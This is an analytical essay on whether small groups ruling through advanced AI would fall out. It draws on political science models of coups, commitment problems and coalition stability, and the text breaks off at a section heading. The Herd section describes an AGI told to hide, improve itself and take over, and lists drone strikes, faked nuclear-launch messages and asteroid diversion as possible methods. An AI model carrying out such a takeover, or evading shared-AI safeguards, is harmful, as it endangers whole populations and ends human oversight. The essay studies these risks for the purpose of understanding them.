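# Would rulers who hold power through AI turn on one another? Elite conflict and the durability of AI-backed autocracy

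## The question, the argument and the terms

An autocracy is a state whose population can neither remove its rulers nor bind them. Sometimes one person rules, and sometimes a few people hold decisive power jointly. Those few are the ruling group, and their government is an oligarchy, or a junta if they are soldiers. Every such group so far has depended on many other people to fight, administer and work for it. Advanced AI might end that dependence. A handful of people could then control everyone else and have little to fear except one another. Some people take comfort in the idea that these rulers would fall out, so that autocracy backed by AI would not last. Political scientists have long studied how autocrats bargain with their colleagues and betray them, but it is unclear how much of what they found would still apply to rulers who rely on AI.

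### Why autocrats have needed so many people

The fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu shows how dictators have depended on soldiers to obey them. The political scientist Milan Svolik recounts it in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). In December 1989 the Romanian dictator called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timișoara. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned unruly and demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force against the population. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

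Anyone who leads a large undertaking, and not only an army, has to persuade the people working on it that what they are doing is good, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to keep running, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that launching a coup or invading a country takes lots of willing people, and that their willingness limits how outlandish the plan can be. She also describes labour as a kind of property that nobody can seize, because a government can lock a worker up but can't take his labour and use it without him.

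Rulers have had a selfish interest in their subjects' welfare because healthy, contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) partly explains the growth of democracy this way. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety as well as their factories. He points out that even a feudal lord could not grow his own food and relied on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others to run his estate.

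If obedient machines replaced all these people, most of this would go away. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do nearly all the work that people do, including military and administrative work. This definition is broader than Carvalho's, which covers only cognitive tasks, so he has to add humanoid robots to reach a case in which elites need nobody else. In that case, the population has no valuable work to withhold and no force to exert, and 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective.

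Autocratic control can arise without a coup. Hadshar described to Qureshi a United States that still holds elections, where candidates compete over handouts to people without jobs while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and what the public reads. If voters there could no longer remove or constrain the people making those decisions, that would be autocratic control too, whatever the constitution said.

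Power might stay spread out. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons: AI capabilities could level off, developers who fall behind could catch up, and the people who hold power today, including voters, will try hard to keep it. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, but argues that cheap, widely available AI would not remove the danger, because owners of capital could still use it to do without everyone else's labour. The argument about quarrelling rulers assumes that a few people have already gained control.

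### Two problems every autocrat has

Svolik divides the politics of dictatorship into two conflicts. One is between the rulers and the ruled, and he calls managing it the problem of authoritarian control. The other is between the dictator and the allies he governs with, which is the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. The division is at least as old as Aristotle, who thought oligarchy less safe than democracy because oligarchs can fall out with each other as well as with the people.

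Most dictators who fall are not overthrown by crowds, according to Svolik's count. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by what he calls nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could determine how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
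| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

So insiders account for more than two-thirds. That figure should be applied cautiously to a world with AGI. It counts leaders and does not directly measure how long regimes last. Svolik's insiders also include the officers and security chiefs whose work AI would take over, and many of them would no longer command troops they could use in a plot. Still, the count shows that colleagues have been more dangerous to dictators than crowds have, even while crowds still mattered.

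The colleagues can't rely on an agreement to share, because no one can enforce it. In a democracy or a company, partners who fall out can go to court. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that a dictatorship has no independent authority to guarantee that the dictator and his allies will divide the spoils as they agreed, since an authority with that power would itself be a check on the rulers. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a party to a bargain cannot credibly promise to keep it once he is strong enough to break it. On Svolik's account, violence is the final way of settling disputes over broken promises in an autocracy.

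### The internal-conflict argument

AGI would largely solve the first of Svolik's problems for the rulers, controlling the population, but might leave them with the second, sharing power among themselves.

1. A few people, using AI in place of soldiers, officials and workers, subdue the many.
2. Each ruler's main threat is now the other rulers. They are also his main prize, because the group already controls everything else.
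3. No court or electorate enforces the bargains that the rulers make with one another.
4. So, sooner or later, they fight.
5. So the ruling group does not last.
6. So autocratic control does not last.

The first step assumes that AI does what its holders tell it. If it does not, it may turn on them, and the autocracy's future then depends more on the AI's goals than on quarrels among the rulers.

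Step 2 is plausible, though it is easy to read too much into it. When one danger disappears, the remaining one makes up a larger share of the total even if it hasn't grown. A ruler who used to fear both a mob and his colleagues may well be safer now that he fears only his colleagues.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. If nobody enforces promises, rivals can break them, so a fight is possible. A fight is likely only if at least one ruler expects to gain by attacking, after allowing for what he would lose if the attack failed and the chance that the others would unite against him. Svolik himself finds that regular institutions such as politburos and ruling councils help ruling coalitions last, as long as the allies could still remove a leader who cheats. Step 3 could also fail. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might one day enforce deals permanently, if that is technically possible.

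### Three things that can end

The trouble with the last two steps is that "does not last" can mean at least three different things.

A ruler's *tenure* ends when that person loses power. Nikita Khrushchev's ended in 1964, when Leonid Brezhnev replaced him, but the Communist Party leadership went on governing the Soviet Union.

A *ruling group* ends when the people who jointly held power lose it. In 1966, a group of officers in Ghana overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah and then governed the country themselves.

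*Autocratic control* ends only when the population becomes able to remove or constrain whoever rules. This happened slowly in Romania after Ceaușescu. Former Communists won the first elections, in 1990, but voters removed them in 1996.

In 1966 Ghanaians got new rulers whom they had not chosen and could not dismiss, which illustrates the gap between steps 5 and 6. Members of a ruling group can destroy one another without the population gaining any power, because someone usually wins and may go on ruling. Stalin is the standard case. He began as first among equals, accumulated power until none of his colleagues could threaten him, and ruled until he died of a stroke. This is personal rule, in which one person can remove any other member of the ruling group. The economist Gordon Tullock expected juntas to end in it. Svolik thinks it is rare, because allies usually manage to stop anyone who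 tries to gain it, but finds that it lasts once established. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi; neither man fell to his inner circle. A fight within the ruling group can therefore leave autocratic control firmer than before.

Getting from step 5 to step 6 requires the further premise that the fight gives the ruled an opening. The winner might be too weak to hold them down, or one side might need their help enough to grant them rights in exchange for it. The rulers might also destroy each other and everything else, which would end autocratic control without benefiting the ruled. The premise is harder to accept with AGI than without it, because people whose labour and arms no longer matter have little to offer either side.

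An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of autocratic control depends on how often a break-up of the ruling group frees the population. Suppose that a ruling group has a one in twenty chance of breaking up in any given year, that a new group with the same prospects takes over at once, and that one break-up in ten lets the population remove or bind its rulers. Ruling groups then last twenty years on average, and autocratic control lasts two hundred. If only one break-up in a hundred frees the population, autocratic control lasts two thousand years on average, even though rulers fall out just as often. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that any chance above zero is enough in the end, but in the second case about eighty generations would live under autocracy first.

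### Who has made the argument about AI

Much of the discussion is in forum posts and comments, and most of the signed writing stops before the last step. David Wood, who writes about the future of technology on his blog, gives the clearest signed statement of the middle steps. He calls the danger the "Oligarch Control Problem". He grants that AGI could produce enough for the oligarchs and everyone else, but argues that each oligarch may reasonably fear an attack by another, especially if a further advance in AI is about to give one of them a brief advantage. Wood therefore expects instability and a risk of first strikes. He thinks the incentives are enough to cause this even if the oligarchs aren't bad people. He takes no comfort from the prospect, because he expects frightened oligarchs to put their own security ahead of everyone else's needs.

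Commenters on the LessWrong post *Sense making about extreme power concentration* disagree about whether abundance would make conflict among rulers less likely. One side holds that a coup loses its appeal as people come close to having everything they selfishly want. The other expects factions to fight because they fear for their survival, and thinks such fears will become more common once the threat of popular revolt no longer restrains anyone. This last point is the best support I know of for step 2, because it gives a reason the danger from colleagues would grow in absolute terms.

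*On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion using selectorate theory, which explains what rulers do by the number of supporters they need to stay in power. The post predicts that as AI shrinks that number, the people with a stake in the system will race to consolidate their positions. In this account, the rivalry concentrates power further. Hadshar similarly mentioned internal power struggles to Qureshi as one way an organisation with a large AI workforce could end up in the hands of very few people.

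Qureshi came closest to the full argument when she put it to Hadshar that earlier totalitarian regimes, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, had all fallen eventually. Hadshar answered that outside rivals had much to do with it, since other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. If Hadshar is right, the two cases give little support to the view that AI-backed rulers would bring themselves down, particularly if a single group rules the world with no outside rivals.

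A more hopeful version of the argument is that the oligarchs keep one another in check. Carvalho expects AI companies to lobby heavily against competition policy, and says that citizens may then have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on one sympathetic faction, to secure their freedom. Wood calls this hope naive. It is also in tension with the numbered argument, which depends on internal conflict breaking up the group, because rivals can check one another only while they all survive. A standoff that lasted for centuries would help citizens if the factions had some reason to seek their support, but would otherwise just be a durable oligarchy.

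## The view that rival rulers fight until one is left

Gordon Tullock did not expect a standoff among rulers to last. He helped found public choice, the branch of economics that assumes politicians pursue their own interests as other people do. In *Autocracy* (1987), he noted that a coup sometimes leaves a council in power, and that such councils almost always collapse into rule by one man. His cases included many South American juntas and the Soviet Union after the deaths of Lenin and Stalin and after Khrushchev's fall.

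### How a junta shrinks

Apolte (2015) explains in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that Tullock began by asking who can gain by rebelling. An ordinary citizen who joins an uprising risks his life, and if it succeeds, he benefits from the better government no more than a neighbour who stayed at home. So most people stay at home. But a general or minister can decide the outcome by choosing a side, and the winner may reward him with high office. Tullock thought that most members of a government would be "most ill-advised to remain neutral", because whoever wins may punish them for not helping.

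Apolte expresses the official's choice as a formula. If we ignore its term for attitudes to risk, an official gains by joining a plot when the chance of success times the reward exceeds the chance of failure times the punishment. If the punishment is four times as bad as the reward is good, he needs a chance of success above 80%. Each official who changes sides improves the odds for the next, so a plot tends either to die out or to spread quickly. Dictators forbid even talk of a coup, which keeps a discontented official from learning how many of his colleagues agree with him.

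Plotters can win support by sharing the same spoils among fewer people. Suppose five men share 100 equally, so each has 20. If three of them expel the other two, each of the three has about 33. If two of those expel the third, they have 50 each, and whoever wins the last fight has 100. A failed plot also shrinks the group, because the ruler removes the plotters. Tullock saw little point in an ambitious man waiting his turn, since autocrats rarely choose their successors.

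The claim about failed plots has good evidence behind it. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders who survive a coup attempt quickly take power away from the rest of the ruling coalition. They did not find the same rapid power grab after failed assassination attempts by outsiders or the outbreak of civil wars. It seems to require a challenge from inside the regime, presumably because such a challenge exposes the leader's opponents and frightens everyone else.

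The evidence that a council shrinks all the way to a sole ruler is weaker. Khrushchev won the struggle after Stalin died, but he never had personal rule, since his colleagues could still dismiss him. Tullock himself admitted in 1987 that he had no general theory of dictatorship, a remark that *A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat* (Zablotsky, 1992) uses as an epigraph. The argument about the five men also has a gap. The man who would be third can foresee that the other two will expel him next, so he may refuse to help with the first purge. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which this fear holds some groups together. It can't hold a group of two together, because the winner would have no rivals left who could expel him.

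### Why two rulers who would both gain from peace may fight

Fighting is wasteful, so even bitter rivals should usually prefer a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. If they divide what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from a war, and both avoid the damage of fighting. The example doesn't explain why rivals sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

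The post takes two reasons why rivals would fight from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Rulers with secret AI projects would have many opportunities to do so. The second is the commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would most like to creep up on the other and kill him safely. Without a sheriff to protect them both, neither can rely on the other's promise to keep the peace.

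Autocrats have no authority above them to enforce rules. Gehlbach and colleagues report Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Only about a third involved open violence, so "fighting" has to include many cases in which the loser saw that he was beaten and gave up without violence.

A simple model shows when the temptation to attack becomes strong enough. Two rulers split a prize worth V equally, so each has V/2. If one attacks, he wins the whole prize with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The fight costs each of them C, whoever wins. An attack is therefore worth pV − C on average, which is better than V/2 when

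p > 1/2 + C/V.

If the attacker's losses from war equal a tenth of the prize, a ruler gains by attacking when p, the chance of winning, exceeds 0.6. When two rulers are equally strong and striking first gives no advantage, p is 0.5 for each, so neither gains by attacking, however small the losses.

Whether two rulers can keep the peace depends on why p is high. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each ruler loses 10 by fighting, even if he wins. If one ruler is stronger and wins 70% of the time no matter who starts the fight, he expects 60 from fighting and his rival expects 20. They can keep the peace by redividing the prize, since any split that gives the stronger ruler between 60 and 80 suits them both. But if whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, each ruler wants at least 60 in return for holding back, and no split of 100 will satisfy both.

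The table gives one ruler's average payoff in this second case. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler holds back** | 50 | 20 |
| **Ruler attacks** | 60 | 40 |

The ruler does better by attacking, whatever he expects his rival to do. His rival faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 40 when he could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

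Fear can cause a fight even when p is too low for greed to do so. Suppose the ruler believes there is a probability q that his rival is about to attack. With the same payoffs, attacking is better when

p > 1/2 + (1 − q)C/V.

The cost of war deters a ruler only to the extent that he expects to avoid war by holding back. If p is 0.59 and the cost is a tenth of the prize, he has no reason to attack a rival he trusts completely, but he does have one if he sees a more than 10% chance that the rival will attack him. This is the mechanism behind Wood's worry that oligarchs who aren't bad people might attack anyway.

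On the other hand, the model understates what a losing ruler stands to lose. Deposed rulers often lose their freedom or their lives as well as their share. If a ruler trusts his rival and counts that extra loss as equal to the whole prize, he will attack only if p exceeds 0.8. A ruler who has half the world and cares little about gaining the other half would need even better odds. The inequality shows which quantities matter, but nobody knows what values of p and C rulers armed with AI would face.

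### When one ruler is about to pull ahead

Rulers can have reason to fight even if there is no advantage in striking first. Suppose that two equally strong rulers, A and B, share an income of 1 a year for the next twenty years. A war would cost each 2, and the winner would keep all the income from then on. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning 20, so each can expect 10 less the cost of 2, which is 8. If they share equally to the end, each gets 10, so in this case both prefer to share.

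Then A learns that B will have a much better AI next year and would win nine wars out of ten. From then on, a war would be worth slightly less than nothing to A, so B could keep the peace without giving him anything. B can offer A all of this year's income, which is worth 1, and promise him a generous share of the rest. A has to choose between a war worth 8 today and a peace that guarantees him only 1. He attacks, although both of them would have been better off if B could have bound himself to keep sharing.

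Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general form of this argument. To keep the peace, a side that is weaker now but growing stronger must promise its rival as much as the rival could lock in by using its power today. If the balance of power is going to shift far and fast enough, the rising side will want to break that promise later. The rival foresees this and acts while it still can. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising side can compensate its rival fairly along the way.

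Political scientists distinguish between preventive war, which one side starts because it fears a later decline, and pre-emptive war, which it starts because it fears an attack at any moment. Powell argues that the same mechanism, a large and sudden shift in power, drives both. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a ruler who holds back when the first blow is decisive causes such a shift by letting the advantage pass to his opponent. Powell extends the mechanism to quarrels over things that themselves bring power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Data centres and chip factories would bring power to rulers who depend on AI, so a ruler who gave one up to settle a dispute would be weaker in the next.

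Powell's argument needs four conditions:

1. The parties cannot commit themselves to a future division of the benefits.
2. Each of them can use force to lock in a share.
3. Using force destroys some of what they are dividing.
4. The balance of power changes over time.

Ruling groups have commonly met the first three. AI would matter most for the fourth, by making the changes larger and faster.

One criticism of the theory hardly applies to ruling groups. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that a war can't solve a commitment problem unless it eliminates one of the parties, since otherwise the survivors resume bargaining with no more trust than before. Wars between states very rarely end that way, but the loser of a power struggle among rulers is commonly jailed, exiled or killed, and does not return to negotiate. The theory may therefore fit juntas better than the countries that Fearon and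 Powell had in mind.

A more serious objection is that A and B could bargain over the shift. B could postpone his new AI or give A a copy, and he should prefer either option to a war he has an even chance of losing. Such a deal would work if A could check that B had kept it, and if B could not gain the advantage through a secret improvement too small for A to notice.

### Herd's argument about rivals who each hold an AGI

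Seth Herd spent about two decades as a researcher in cognitive psychology and neuroscience and now works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. He thinks advanced AI would create almost exactly the conditions in which rivals attack. He first made this argument in August 2024, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, and developed it further in 2026.

Herd argues that the first AGIs will probably obey whoever controls them, because developers will find obedience easier to build than good values, and because people who run AGI projects like power. The first owner might try to stop everyone else from building an AGI, but Herd doubts this would succeed. An early AGI would have to rely on sabotage and surveillance, which might fail or set off a nuclear war, and its owner might not dare to use them. Herd therefore expects more people to acquire AGIs, each of which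 can design a better one.

Herd expects that one of the owners will eventually tell his AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build robot factories underground or far from Earth and use them to make more computers, smarter AI and new weapons until it had a plan of attack that would work. The possible methods Herd lists include drone strikes on rival owners and their data centres, faked messages that trigger nuclear launches, and changes to the paths of asteroids. He writes, "The first one to pull the stops probably wins." He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

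In a repeated dilemma, players can cooperate because each can punish the other in a later round. If the first successful attack destroys everyone who could retaliate, the dilemma is played only once, and the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation.

By 2026 Herd was arguing that AI differs from every earlier kind of power because it lets its holders rapidly invent new kinds of power. A balance between armies can last if the armies stay roughly the same, but he sees no stable balance when the players' abilities, and even the rules of the contest, keep changing. He allows that the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace for a transitional period, but he doesn't expect that to last. Nielsen (2025) starts from a similar thought in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger comes more from the raw power that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would confer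 than from the chance that it escapes human control.

In the two-ruler model, a new weapon could raise p by letting a surprise attack disarm the victim. It could also lower C by letting rulers use sabotage instead of open war. And a ruler who expects to fall behind because a rival's next AI will be much better has the same reason to attack as A, even if p is only 0.5. Herd's case is strong because any one of these three could be enough to prompt an attack.

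One reader of the 2024 post saw a contradiction in the claim that the first owner would find it too hard to stop all rivals, yet a later one could easily defeat them. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult. Owners may put it off because it would be bloody, and by the time someone acts it may have become bloodier. That is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because if owners put off an attack to avoid bloodshed, C is still high enough to deter them.

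Another commenter did not believe that attackers would have such an advantage outside biotechnology. This objection matters because the whole result depends on p, which Herd does not estimate. He lists attacks that an AGI might invent, but the list leaves open whether attack would beat defence, since the victim would also have an AGI that had been preparing defences.

A third objection was that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a fight for supremacy would obviously end in disaster and a cooperative solution existed, the AIs would presumably tell their owners. Good advice would prevent fights that start from miscalculation, but it would help less in the earlier example, where A had calculated correctly.

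Herd's original scenario also differs from the one in the internal-conflict argument. He imagines an ever-growing number of owners, any of whom might be reckless, whereas a group that had already subdued everyone else could keep newcomers out. Herd is less pessimistic about small numbers. After the discussion of his post, he concluded that a handful of powerful AIs under a few different governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found a way to coordinate that nobody has yet thought of.

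The comfort in "not indefinitely" depends on how long AI keeps producing surprises. Suppose, for illustration, that each major advance carries a 2% chance of making an attack worthwhile. After fifty advances, the chance that at least one has done so is about 64%, and it approaches certainty as more follow. But if the technology matures and each advance carries half the risk of the one before, starting from 2%, the total chance stays below 4% however many advances follow. Herd's conclusion holds only if the upheaval continues. If it ends before anyone attacks, the remaining rulers may have a stable balance.

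His argument also assumes that each ruler has his own AI. In 2026 he wrote that a small cooperative group in control of a single superintelligence would avoid most of the danger, especially if the system were built so that no member could gain from a power struggle. The members could not send armies against each other, because there would be only one army, but they could still fight over who commands it. A member who found a way to lock the others out might win at once and lose almost nothing, which is the most dangerous combination under the inequality. Sharing one AI therefore keeps the peace only if its owners cannot get around its safeguards.

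### What is left after the fighting

If Tullock and Herd are right, they support the internal-conflict argument through its fifth step, that the ruling group does not last, but not its sixth, that autocratic control also ends.

Tullock expected one man to be left in charge, and he expected the same after a dictator falls. In a passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation reprints, he wrote that "the overthrow of the dictator simply means that there will be another dictator", and he did not expect the new one's policies to be very different. In his theory, the population plays almost no part in events, because crowds won't overthrow anyone if the police and army are reasonably efficient and willing to shoot.

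Tullock took this too far. In 1987 he saw little prospect that the people of Eastern Europe would bring down their governments, and within three years they had helped to do so in one country after another. Apolte argues that protest carried little risk once people stopped expecting the security forces to fire, and that each crowd then encouraged a larger one. Tullock's mistake gives little support to the hope that a split among rulers will free the ruled, because his claim assumed that the forces were willing to shoot, and in most of those countries they did not shoot at the protesters. An army of obedient machines would shoot whenever its owner wanted it to.

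Herd's scenario also ends with a single winner. He expects competition to favour whoever is most ruthless, because a ruler who hesitates gives his rivals time to strike. Partly for this reason, he would rather see one person or a small group control AGI from the start than let many rivals fight over it. He also believes that secure power tends to improve the people who hold it. If he is right about the rivalry but wrong about the effect of secure power, the sole ruler would remain as ruthless as he was when he won.

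Svolik found that personal rule already tends to last once established, and AI could make it last longer. Tullock said that a dictator "lives in a state of nature" because the officials around him are powerful enough to overthrow him. In Tullock's theory, the struggle never quite ends because the winner needs generals and ministers, and some of them begin to plot against him. A ruler whose AI did their work might have no such people around him. The struggle that destroys a ruling group could then stop once one man was left. It might resume at his death if he left several heirs with AIs of their own, but the population would have no more say than before in who ruled.

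## The view that fear of being next keeps a ruling group together

Tullock's group of five shrinks to one because each accomplice helps with a purge without seeing that he may be the next victim. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled rulers who do look ahead. They published the model in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* and applied it to Tullock's claim in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). They found that foresight can stop the group from shrinking.

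### Who can expel whom

In the model, each member of a ruling group has a weight, which represents all the power he could bring to a fight. Any subgroup whose combined weight exceeds that of the other members can expel them permanently, without any loss to itself. Once the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a fixed prize in proportion to their weights. No member can make a binding promise not to turn on his allies later.

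A group is stable, or self-enforcing, if it contains no smaller winning subgroup that would itself be stable. We can apply this definition without circularity by starting with one ruler and then considering larger groups in order of size.

A single ruler is stable because nobody is left to expel him. Two rulers are stable only if they are exactly equal in strength, because otherwise the stronger can expel the weaker and keep everything.

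Suppose three rulers, A, B and C, have weights of 3, 4 and 5, so any two outweigh the third. If A and B expelled C, A's share would rise from 25% to 43%, but B would then expel A, so A refuses. The weaker partner in any other pair would also be expelled next, so all three stay. If C's weight were 8 instead, C could expel the other two without help and would rule alone. Three rulers are therefore stable as long as the strongest is weaker than the other two combined.

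The group holds together because every subgroup strong enough to break it up would itself break up afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues infer from this that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

With four rulers, the strongest may be expelled. If a ruler with a weight of 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, he outweighs any two of the others combined, so nobody is safe in a trio with him. But the original three together outweigh him by 12 to 10, and they are safe with one another. They expel him, and the weakest ruler's share rises from 14% to 25%.

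If the weights are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest ruler loses instead. The three weakest rulers could defeat the strongest, but the ruler with weight 7 would then outweigh the other two combined and expel them. The rulers with weights 4, 7 and 10 are the only three who would be safe with one another, since the strongest of them is weaker than the other two combined, so they expel the ruler with weight 2.

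### How many rulers can stay

Suppose the members are nearly equal in power, so that the larger of two subgroups always wins and a tiny difference decides between subgroups of the same size. A group of one or three is stable, but a group of two is not. In a group of four or five, any three members can expel the rest and then stop. In a group of six, one trio will be slightly stronger than the other and can do the same. In a group of seven, three members would lose to the other four. A subgroup of four, five or six could win, but it would later shrink to three, so the members who expect to be expelled at that point refuse to join it. A group of seven is therefore stable. Each stable size is twice the one before plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. If Tullock's five men were nearly equal and looked ahead, they would expel two members and stop at three.

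Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, describe a version in which members are exactly equal and each has one vote, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Pairs are stable because neither member can outvote the other. This makes trios unstable and changes every later stable size. The particular numbers therefore matter less than the general result that a large group can be stable even if nobody dominates it.

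Rulers who think only about the next division of the spoils do end up where Tullock said they would. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members expel member 5, and then member 4 expels member 3. How far ahead member 3 must look to avoid this depends on how soon member 4 would turn on him. Suppose member 4 would wait a year. If member 3 helped expel member 5, he would get 43% of one year's prize and then nothing, whereas if he stayed loyal he would get 25% every year. He does better to refuse if he expects the group to last another two years. Someone who has reached the top of an autocracy can reasonably be expected to look that far ahead.

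### Why a ruler may want less power

The ruler with a weight of 10 lost everything to 3, 4 and 5. If he had cut his weight to 4.5 beforehand, several trios could have won and stayed together, but the three weakest rulers would have preferred one another, since an ally with less weight takes a smaller share. So 3, 4 and 4.5 would have expelled 5, and the ruler who had cut his weight would have received 39% of the prize. He would have ruled alone with a weight above 12, but would have received nothing with a weight between 5 and 12.

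A ruler in that position has good reason to give some power away, to hide how much he has, or to hurry to get more. Giving power away helps only if the others can see that he has done it and can't take it back. Egorov and Sonin cite work on a related fear by Guriev and Sonin, who argue that oligarchs in need of a leader to stop their destructive quarrels tend to pick a weak one, because a strong one might seize their property.

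Making it harder to expel people can also break up a stable group. Suppose three rulers have weights of 3, 4 and 5, and expelling one takes three-fifths of the total weight instead of just over half. If only 4 and 5 were left, 5 would have 56% of the weight and could no longer expel 4. That makes it safe for 4 to join 5 in expelling 3, and their combined 75% of the original group's weight is enough to do it. AI could have the same effect if better defences made two strong rulers safe from each other, because they would no longer need to keep a weaker third.

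### What one death can do

A group whose members have 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units of power is stable. The four weaker members have 22 units between them, so they could expel the strongest. But the three weakest would then expel the member with 10, so he won't take part. Nor will anyone join the strongest member in a purge, because expelling even the weakest would leave the strongest with more power than all the remaining members combined.

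If any of the four weaker members dies, member 20 rules alone. Even the death of member 3, the weakest, leaves the others with a combined strength of only 19. If member 20 dies instead, members 3, 4 and 5 expel member 10. So member 10's safety depends on member 20, who seems most able to harm him.

In a group of three, any death leaves a pair, and the stronger then expels the weaker. Larger groups take longer to collapse. If one of fifteen nearly equal rulers dies, seven of the remaining fourteen expel the other seven. A second death leaves six, and three of them expel the other three. A third death leaves a pair, so three natural deaths could take a group of fifteen to personal rule if nobody replaced the dead.

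A successor who inherited all of a dead member's power would preserve the balance among the rulers. AI might make such a succession easier, because an heir could inherit control of machines, whereas a general's troops may not accept his son.

### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Politburo, the committee that led the Soviet Communist Party. In the 2008 version of their paper, they count 40 people appointed to it between 1919 and 1952, and report that the Politburo itself decided to execute 17 of them. In their example, Stalin is the ruler with a weight of 20, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the political police after Stalin's death, has a weight of 10. Egorov and Sonin match the weights 3, 4 and 5 to Khrushchev, Georgii Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin. Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues had arrested Beria by the end of June, and a special court later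 condemned him to death.

The 17 executions show how dangerous colleagues could be, but Tullock would have expected that too. It is also unclear how far "the Politburo decided" means that its members weighed their power against one another. *Stalin as Prime Minister* (Getty, 2005) describes the 1930s as the time when Stalin took over decision-making and the formal top body fell into disuse, which looks more like personal rule than a stable group of five.

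The model may fit Stalin's last decade better. Egorov and Sonin cite historians who concluded that even he had to build a temporary coalition before he could act in those years. The evidence from his last months is mixed. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of power struggles after Stalin and Mao, describes an October 1952 speech in which he attacked his old comrades Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoian. He replaced the Politburo with a larger Presidium, and the other leaders had no idea how he had chosen its members. Historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders, but he died first, so it is not known whether the others would have let him.

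Beria's fall broadly fits the model, since an alliance of colleagues brought down the man they most feared. He had tried hard to win them over. He released Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral and suggested that the government build country houses for the elite. His policies differed little from theirs. But he controlled the political police and its files, and many of his colleagues had done things they did not want those files to reveal.

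The details fit less well, because the model assumes that all the rulers know one another's weights and can work out who will lose, while the plotters in 1953 did not even know who was on their side. Khrushchev said he went to recruit Kliment Voroshilov but kept quiet about the plot after Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria. When army officers entered the Presidium meeting to make the arrest, several members jumped from their seats in surprise. Beria's letters from prison suggest that he was just as surprised.

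The plotters also needed more than votes. Khrushchev feared that Beria would order his guards to arrest them all as soon as anyone proposed removing him, so they needed soldiers waiting in the next room, and one marshal had already refused the job. The outcome depended on officers outside the ruling group, and nobody could be sure they would obey. Obedient machines would remove this particular uncertainty, so rulers with AI might resemble the model more closely than the Politburo did.

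Molotov later explained why he acted against Beria: "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk." *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Fear drove Beria's colleagues to strike first, as Wood expects frightened oligarchs to do. The model includes only the fear that makes a ruler refuse to join a purge, because nobody in it gains by moving before his rivals.

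Later events also fit the model poorly. It predicts that Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin would be a stable trio. But Khrushchev, whom almost nobody in 1953 had expected to win, had forced Malenkov out of the leadership by 1957 and Bulganin by 1958. Nobody measured the men's weights, so anyone who knows the outcome can choose numbers to fit it, or say that the weights later changed. The model predicts that Beria would have ruled alone if his weight had been 13, and that his colleagues would have kept him and expelled the weakest member if the four weights had been 2, 4, 7 and 10.

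The Politburo example, which Gehlbach and colleagues call "stylized", illustrates how the strongest member of a group can lose, but it does not test the model. A proper test would be to estimate each member's power before a purge and then use the model to predict the victims. It would be easier to check whether juntas of three really are more common than juntas of two.

### If one ruler's AI improves faster

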